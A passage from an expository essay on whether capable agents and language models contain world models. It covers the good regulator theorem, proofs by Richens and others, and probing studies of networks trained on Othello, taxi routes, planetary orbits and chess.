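Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its responses are the system's events translated by the rule h. They accept that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models in this sense.

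But *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that such a rule is just a policy, and it can assign the same response to every event. Suppose a garden tank collects different amounts of rain in dry, showery and stormy weather, and its regulator controls a large drain. If the regulator always leaves the drain open, the tank is always empty. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which depends on how much they vary and not on whether they are good. The outcome here never varies, so no regulator could do better by this measure, even though nothing in this one corresponds to the weather and the gardener has no water.

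John Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, considers Conant and Ashby's claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's structure from information about it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he suggests a repair in which an information bottleneck forces the regulator to use a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different version of the theorem, about how an observer can interpret a successful agent.

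### Bets that reveal what an agent knows

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. They derive what an agent must know from what it can achieve.

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed transition function. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

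A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and a goal can also include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

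The agent is a policy that chooses each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If even a perfect robot could deal with the broken machine only 60 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 would have to succeed at least 54 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

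To find out what such an agent knows, they offer it goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot tries to move from a hall to a door, and the move works with probability 0.8. The goal has two alternatives:

- The robot first turns left, and then reaches the door on at most k of its next 25 attempts.
- The robot first turns right, and then reaches the door on more than k of its next 25 attempts.

After each attempt, the robot returns to the hall and tries again. It can't influence how often the move works, so its only real decision is which way to turn at the start. These are its chances with each bet:

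| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Right |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Left |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Left |

A robot that never chooses the worse bet switches from right to left at k = 20, and 20 out of 25 is 0.8, the probability that the move works. A robot with δ = 0.4 can choose the worse bet when the two chances are close, so it might switch at 19, 20 or 21, which would give an estimate of 0.76, 0.80 or 0.84. An experimenter can find the switch by asking for the robot's first action at each value of k, without watching any of the attempts.

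### How accurate the model must be

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, making the move from the hall and getting the required result, and the first turn adds one more. So 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality, Chebyshev's, to limit how far the switch can be from the average number of successes. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

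|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For n = 51 and δ = 0, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate must be between 0.4 and 0.6. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is smaller, about 0.02, but this is twice the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero.

The bound is loose for an agent that never fails, because the point at which it switches bets reveals the exact median number of successes. But the problem with rare events remains under a more exact calculation. If a move works 1 percent of the time, the chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, so the best bet is always on the smaller number of successes, just as it would be if the move could never work. The same holds for any probability below about 2.7 percent. The agent's choices would begin to distinguish a 1 percent chance from zero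 at 69 attempts, or a depth of 139.

Even an agent that is good at reaching many fairly long goals can therefore treat rare events as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or higher failure rates need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

Even an unreliable agent must know more to handle longer goals. Raising the failure rate from 0 to 0.75 doubles the bound on the model's error, but increasing the goal depth from 51 to 201 brings the bound back to its original value. An agent that stays within any fixed failure rate below 1 must have a highly accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

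### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Suppose a room has two switches, each of which turns on the lamp with the same probability. A robot that always uses the left switch does as well as possible, whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. If the probabilities differ, an optimal robot's choice shows which switch works more often, but not how often either works.

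An agent can therefore choose the best action every time while knowing only how its options rank. The bets on the door reveal more because they compare the chance that one move works often with the chance that it works rarely, and that comparison depends on the actual probability that the move works.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included these:

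| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training improved the estimates at every depth. Deeper goals improved them much more for well-trained agents than for poorly trained ones, probably because the poorly trained agents had wrong beliefs that asking more questions could not correct.

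At every depth, each of these agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, so the bound guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average. But they already had an explicit model, which they learned from their training steps and used to plan. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

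### What kind of model this is

Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as an answer to Brooks, but they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. It is less clear whether the table represents the world.

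The same questions can reveal an agent's false beliefs. If an agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, but that model is wrong, the procedure recovers the agent's model instead of the true transition function. This requires behaviour that is highly consistent with a single model, so it wouldn't work for an agent whose beliefs contradicted each other from one goal to the next.

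The goals in the proof are also unusual. An agent that bets well on how often a move will work obviously has to know how often it works. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have faced similar demands if they had to solve such tasks without a second chance, perhaps because failure meant death. That is possible, but few animals seem likely to have needed to tell 19 successes in 25 attempts from 20 successes. The researchers expect more natural sets of tasks to give the same result, and leave finding them to future work.

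### Agents that can't see everything

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the true state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness makes the agent's knowledge harder to extract. An agent that flipped a fair coin to choose between the two bets would win half the time, whatever the transition probability. That is always at least half the best possible chance, so its failure rate would be at most 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing about the transition probability. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and its bound is weaker. For 25 attempts at a move that works half the time, with δ = 0, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

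The extension to partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so a blind agent that moves at random will eventually make every attempt it needs to. It only has to choose the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the odds, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

The result depends on goals being about the true states, such as being at the door. Cifuentes notes that it can fail for goals about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the best policy for these goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. He also suspects that the result might fail if agents were penalised for taking a long time. Real agents usually have deadlines and can check success only by what they observe, so this proof doesn't settle how much an agent with limited senses has to know.

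Cifuentes also shows that when the agent doesn't act at random, much simpler bets between a run of successes and a run of failures are enough. Suppose the agent would rather bet that a move will fail seven times in a row than that it will succeed once, but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row. If the agent always chooses the better bet, the move's probability of success must be between about 0.188 and 0.204.

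### Knowledge depends on the tests

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of tests, and allows it to act at random. Each test is a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. An agent that bets wrongly a fraction w of the time loses this share of the success it could have had:

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Here m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. If the event has a probability of 0.9, then m is 0.4, and an agent that always bets wrongly loses 89 percent of its possible success. If the probability is 0.55, it loses only 18 percent.

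An agent that loses little on average must therefore get most of the clear-cut bets right, but it can be vague about events with a probability near 0.5. For example, if its average loss is 5 percent and every event has a probability of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, it can bet wrongly no more than 7.5 percent of the time.

Nayebi excludes sets of tests in which the same answer is almost always right, because an agent that always gave that answer would do well without knowing anything else, like the regulator that leaves the drain open.

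The argument also applies to memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. Going forward leads to its charger with probability 0.9 in one corridor and 0.1 in the other, and the robot could tell them apart by remembering how it got there. If its memory is the same in both, it will bet the same way in both and lose 44 percent of its possible success on average. A robot that loses less must remember the difference. But if the same bets are best in both corridors, the robot doesn't need to distinguish them.

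These bets show only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not. The best bet is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so even perfect choices can't always reveal the probability. To recover it, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent always chooses correctly, ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances are enough to recover the probabilities with a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.05.

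Sometimes the right bet depends on a hidden condition, such as whether the environment has entered a dangerous phase. An agent that does well in both phases must keep track of which one the environment is in. Nayebi compares this kind of memory to the way emotions influence many decisions at once, but doesn't claim that such an agent feels anything.

### When the environment changes

The agents in these theorems pursue many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. In 2024, Richens and Everitt considered agents that face changes in the environment itself. Richens and colleagues describe the result as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, one that includes what causes what.

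An agent can reach many goals without knowing what causes what. Suppose a robot can turn a heater on and off but can't touch the thermometer on the wall. The temperature and the thermometer's needle rise and fall together. To achieve any goal that involves them, the robot only needs to know how likely each combination of temperature and needle position is after each of its actions. It doesn't need to know which one moves the other.

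Now suppose someone tapes the needle at 20 degrees. A robot that believes the needle controls the temperature will expect the room to stay at 20, while one that knows the temperature controls the needle will keep using the heater sensibly. Both robots had the same transition function before the change, so neither could have predicted the effect of the tape from that function alone.

An agent that is good at reaching many goals learns some causal facts, since it must know what its own actions tend to do. But Nayebi shows that it need not know what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two buttons each open a gate half the time. The transition probabilities are the same whether the buttons work on the same occasions or on opposite ones. So after the left button fails, an agent that knows only these probabilities can't tell whether the right one would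 have worked.

### How much a selective model can leave out

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, many of which may be zero. Richens and colleagues can estimate any one of them from the agent's choices on a small set of goals that involve that transition. To recover the whole transition function, they need an agent that is good at such goals throughout the environment.

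Suppose instead that the agent is good only at goals about what two of the actions do in three of the states. Its choices then reveal 2 × 3 × 20 = 120 probabilities. It can be wrong about the other 1,880, provided it can still return to the relevant state for each attempt. The theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues about partial models follows the same principle.

These theorems therefore count against models that are too narrow for the agent's goals. A robot that models only the kitchen can't reliably carry out long tasks all over the house. But the theorems don't count against all selective models, because an agent can still leave out whatever makes no difference to its goals. Value equivalence led to the same conclusion, since adding goals reduced the number of adequate models. In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, many goals favoured accurate perception.

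The claim that a selective model is enough for intelligence is harder to defend, because a model can fit an agent's goals perfectly even if those goals are few and simple. An agent that is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition can achieve its goals in more environments, so it will generally need a more detailed model. It will also need to know more about causes to handle changes of environment.

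The theorems set a minimum, and an agent may know more than its goals require, as Tolman and Honzik's rats did. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, their memories will draw the same distinctions, but the proof assumes that neither memory draws any unnecessary distinctions. Nobody has a full list of the goals that people and other animals can achieve and how reliably they achieve them, so we can't yet use the theorems to calculate how much their models must contain.

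## What do language models represent of the world?

The theorems about capable agents show what an agent must know, given what it can do. Researchers can also examine a language model's internal workings. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in a sequence. Its layers turn the sequence into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then into a prediction. The training doesn't require a model of the things the text describes, so if a language model has one, it developed as a by-product of learning to predict.

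Nobody can write down everything that a perfect model of ordinary text would contain. In many experiments, researchers therefore train small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on game moves, street directions or the positions of planets. The researchers know the rules of these small worlds exactly, so they can check what a network has learned.

### Probes, interventions and outputs

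To probe a network, researchers record its activations and train a simpler program, the probe, to work out a fact from them, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. If the probe is right in new cases, the activations contain that fact, but the network may not use it.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information that a probe reads from its activations. They change the activations, for example so that the probe would report a black piece on an empty square, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

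Researchers can also look only at a network's outputs and ask what model of the world would explain them. This works even for commercial systems whose activations outsiders can't inspect. But it is hard to choose questions that are difficult enough, because a network with a very poor model of the world can answer easy ones well.

### The Othello experiments

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as E3, D3, C5. The main version, OthelloGPT, learned from 20 million simulated games in which the moves were legal but followed no strategy. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board,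 but it learned to predict a legal next move almost every time.

Li's team then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up the activations with different weights, did poorly. Probes that were small neural networks were right about 98 percent of the time. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls that this didn't impress her, because such a powerful probe might itself have worked out the board from a compressed copy of the moves.

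Neel Nanda and colleagues answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labeled pieces "mine" and "yours", depending on who had just moved, instead of "black" and "white", and linear probes were right 99.5 percent of the time. When they altered the activations that encoded the board, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the work with seven language models and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

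In 2024 students in a training programme run by Nanda studied how OthelloGPT works out the board. According to Mitchell, they found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule was roughly "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours". Another marked B4 as empty if it had not been played before A4. Some rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics".

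Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by combining many circular motions. She thinks such a collection couldn't easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board. The students had published their findings in a blog post that had not been peer reviewed when she wrote about it.

OthelloGPT therefore represents nearly all of the board, even though it was trained only to predict moves. The contradictory rules mostly cancel each other out before they affect the output.

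### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

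They proposed two stricter tests of whether a network has a coherent model. In the compression test, the network should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. In the distinction test, if two sequences lead to different situations, the network should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other.

To try the tests, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, which imitated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

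All three networks gave good directions. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes for new trips were valid, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal direction, and the network had to continue from there.

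| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. The two networks trained on short routes did badly on both, and a few detours were enough to make them fail.

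Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The map from the network trained on random routes contains streets that run in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that heads east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

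The network that produced the strange map coped best with detours. When the researchers replaced half of its turns, it still completed 97 percent of its routes, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a network get lost. The other two networks also had incoherent maps, but they often failed to tell different places apart, which is probably worse for a driver.

The false streets are distortions. The low compression scores show incoherence, because the directions a network allows at a corner depend on how the car got there, even if the destination is the same. The networks were trained to continue routes like those in their data. The ones that saw only efficient routes had little chance to learn how to recover from wrong turns, which are common in random wandering.

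On the same tests, OthelloGPT, which was trained on simulated games, scored 0.98 for compression. At least 97 percent of its games stayed legal even when the researchers replaced up to half of its moves with random legal ones. Evidently, a collection of contradictory rules can produce coherent behaviour. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 66 percent of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced just 1 percent of its moves. Championship games show fewer of the legal moves because good players avoid most of them.

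### Planetary orbits

Detours test whether a network can cope with a change to a familiar task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could use what it had learned to answer a new kind of question. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

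F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law answers many questions unrelated to where a planet will be next.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. They trained a transformer on these sequences, which came to 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

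The researchers then gave the network new tasks, using 100 small datasets. In each dataset, the right answer was a simple function of Newton's quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network trained briefly on the examples and then predicted the answers for other cases. If it had relied on Newton's quantities, it would have treated similar solar systems alike. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar systems and similar answers for very different ones.

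Forces gave an even clearer result. The researchers trained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions produced five formulas, including these:

- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first ignores distance, and neither resembles Newton's law. The researchers also tested a simple program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Its predictions led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to recover the law.

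The wrong forces are distortions. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, which would be incoherence. That conclusion is less certain because all five samples came from the same trained network, and if its predictions followed no simple law, the search program might find a different bad formula each time. The network was also trained only to predict positions, a task that doesn't reward representing force correctly.

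In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than any others, so the network has to learn which places are close together. The original network learned this only roughly, and when Liu and colleagues examined its internal map, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network that blurs distances this much can hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

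Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding random noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the networks could use only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

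Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This formula is also a reason for caution about the probes. Anyone who has three neighbouring positions can work out the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, so a linear probe might find the force in a network that never calculates it as a separate step.

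The networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions than the ones that represented forces. Leaving out the force therefore didn't make predictions of position worse, as we would expect from the descriptive claim. The setting was simpler than the original, with one planet and one time interval. Still, the results suggest that transformers can represent Newton's forces, but don't necessarily do so when they learn to predict orbits well.

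Vafa and colleagues found a similar omission in Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to draw the whole board. The boards it drew contained errors, but a wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task, much like a value-equivalent model. Networks of several designs, including the transformer, tended to confuse two boards more often if the same moves were legal on both.

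This is compatible with probes recovering OthelloGPT's board almost perfectly, because a probe shows what someone can extract from the activations, while these tests show what the network relies on when it adapts to a new task. Learning to predict moves also helped with other questions about the board. A transformer trained this way correctly judged which player had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch.

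### Chess

A conventional chess program stores the position of every piece, but a language model that receives a game as text has to keep track of the pieces itself. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) argues that researchers have to test whether a model can do this before they judge its strategy. Some of these tests use unfamiliar positions, because a model may have seen ordinary games in training. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a collection of 10 million games for testing how well networks track the board, includes games of random legal moves for this reason.

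In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on random chess games, games between chess programs or games between people. The networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

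None of the networks withstood this. Most made an illegal move in nearly every game against at least one of the opponents the researchers tried. A network trained on 16 million human games did better. The strongest opponent tricked it into an illegal move in just under 40 percent of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86 percent of games that began with 30 random legal moves by each side. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed reliable because its moves steered games back towards familiar positions.

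Their networks also differed from OthelloGPT in how they used the board. Probes could recover the board from the last layer, but in most of the networks this information seemed to have little effect on the next move. Under one type of attack, the network trained on human games made illegal moves that were also illegal on the board recovered by the probe about 81 percent of the time. In those cases the network's activations contained enough information to rule out the move. However, the researchers probed only the last layer, and the network might use a board in an earlier one.

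A network that makes an illegal move has the rules or the position wrong, which is distortion. If its activations encode one board but its move fits only another, the fault is incoherence. Some of the networks were trained only to predict the next move in real games, but others were trained to predict every legal move, so this test was close to their original goal.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. Probes perfectly separated boards that legal play can produce from boards that it can't, partly because the number of pieces helped distinguish them. The models still proposed moves on the impossible boards, but their training had never rewarded them for objecting to a board, so these moves are weak evidence of whether they had learned the rules.

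*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess contest on Kaggle's Game Arena in which commercial language models received the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves. Such a contest shows how well a model plays, but a loss alone doesn't show whether the model lost track of a piece or planned badly.

### Large language models

Results for small networks may not carry over to models trained on a large part of the internet, but Vafa and colleagues also found incoherence in GPT-4. In their 2024 paper, they gave several large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined who sat where. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have accepted the same further statements after both, but it did so in only 21 percent of cases.

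In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tried the force problem on three newer models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training data included plenty of physics. However, the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that Newton's law was relevant as well as apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, and the developers have since replaced all three models.

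Mitchell concluded in 2025 that there was no strong evidence yet that large language models develop abstract world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* she suggests that they may have simpler ones. A language model that places related words or cities near each other has something like a map, and one that keeps track of who is doing what in a story has something closer to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She knew of little evidence that language models have anything like a detailed simulator of causes.

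Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics too. She suspects limits on memory, speed and energy force people to form abstract models, whereas a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules. If she is right, a network may model less selectively than a person because its resources are less limited.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The studies of Othello, taxi routes and orbits test what a network has already learned about one world. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to work them out by acting. People can solve all of the environments.

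The foundation released the test in March 2026. The April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best score by a leading AI model at 0.50 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reported that this newer model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

The test requires making good use of a little information about a new problem, which the orbit network did badly. But a score doesn't show what the system represents, because the system could succeed by building a model of the rules, by recognising a similar game from its training, or by trying actions until something works. The proof that capable agents contain models doesn't show that the system has one, because it assumes reliable success at a wide range of goals within one environment, and a score across many games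 doesn't establish that.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that two AI agents with the same score can work in different ways and will then fail in different situations. They propose tests that interfere with an agent in the middle of a task. One gives the agent a fact that contradicts what it learned earlier and checks whether it notices. Another introduces different kinds of error into the results of the agent's actions and checks whether it changes its plan or tries the same thing again. They haven't yet run these tests.

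## Does an imperfect model rule out intelligence?

The street maps, orbits and game boards that researchers have recovered from neural networks contain gaps, errors and contradictions. Whether these faults count against a network's intelligence depends on what an intelligent system's model has to be like. Critics could ask for any of four things:

1. Completeness: the model includes nearly everything in the part of the world it covers.
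2. Coherence: the parts of the model agree with each other.
3. Reliability: the model still works when conditions change.
4. Causal structure: the model captures what leads to what, so the system can predict the results of its actions.

### What the critics ask for

Few people argue that a world model has to be complete. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" representation of a set of things in some part of the world. He accepts that such models always leave details out, but thinks they have to be trustworthy. One of his examples is an ant that keeps track of its position as it wanders. If it goes 3 metres east of its nest and then 4 metres north, it can walk the 5 metres straight back. The ant may know almost nothing else about the area, but it updates what it does know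 and can rely on it.

Marcus's main example of failure is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made that move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, then a leading OpenAI model, to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Newer models have replaced o3, but *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blog post about a chess test, still reports illegal moves. The post is a weak source because an AI model wrote its summary.

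In another of Marcus's examples, a video shows a monkey climbing into a moving bus, snatching a bag and jumping out. AI systems described a monkey that explored the dashboard and eventually hopped out. The fault was in what the systems selected, since they left out the theft. Incompleteness alone was not a fault, because any short description omits nearly everything in a video.

Keyon Vafa, whose team trained networks on taxi routes, wants a model to be coherent. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he complains that the network seems to have one map of Manhattan after a right turn and a completely different one after a left. The study also raises the issue of reliability, since a system that does well in one setting might break down if the task changes slightly, according to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*.

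Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the company AMI Labs, mainly wants a model to capture causal structure. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. More recently, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said that understanding language had turned out to be easy, but understanding the real world had not. His evidence was that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours.

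LeCun and Marcus mean different things by a world model. LeCun's definition describes a transition function. In a footnote about a DeepMind paper that uses this definition (apparently the one by Richens and colleagues), Marcus guesses that such a function won't be enough for general intelligence. He wants something closer to the physics engine in a video game, which keeps a record of each object and its properties. A system could therefore have a world model by LeCun's definition but not by Marcus's.

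LeCun also thinks that a good model must leave things out. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and quantity but leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun criticises AI systems that try to predict every detail of a video, and is developing systems that predict only an abstract summary. But he wants them to drop what they can't predict, which can include things that matter. For example, a gambler can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but cares about the result.

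### The five-year-old's score

In 2022 Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published examples of questions it got wrong. Alexander tried six of them on a newer version, which gave four clearly correct answers. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had tested only questions the old version failed, so he couldn't have noticed any answers that got worse.

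Marcus accepted that the models were improving, but thought they still lacked an underlying model of the world. Davis had asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. Its answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. Marcus doubted that its successor, GPT-4, would have "a genuine causal model of the world", and offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in it within a day.

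Alexander turned down the bet because he also expected them to find failures, but he disputed what the failures proved. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, while GPT-3 got 63 percent. He asked whether this child could model the world. He thinks people have world models only in the sense that their messy patterns of thought approximate one when those patterns are working well. Adults make similar mistakes when they aren't concentrating, and dreamers accept almost anything. Alexander once dreamed that his bride didn't come to their wedding, so he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests.

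The comparison shows that an intelligent child can score about 70 percent on such questions. It doesn't show much more, because it involved one child and a short list of questions. Two minds can also get the same score for different reasons. Alexander thinks that a five-year-old uses the same mental processes as an adult, only less well, but the test doesn't show whether GPT-3 does too. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether world-modelling would emerge from pattern-matching as networks grew.

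Some of his other evidence is weaker. The psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. The peasant refused to say what colour the bears there were because he had seen only black ones. He would, however, believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one. The peasant was reluctant to reason from a stranger's premises, but he may have had an excellent model of everything he had seen himself.

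In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus later answered the general point that people fail too. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Eight discs take at least 255 moves, and Marcus accepts that many people make mistakes. But he argues that people invented computers to be reliable at such tasks, and he is not interested in an artificial general intelligence that can't do arithmetic.

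That is reasonable to ask of a machine people will depend on. But it doesn't support the claim that an unreliable machine has no intelligence, because people who fail at the puzzle are still intelligent. The example also matters less than it did in 2025, since even LeCun now says AI systems do well at mathematics and coding.

### Curved paths and zips

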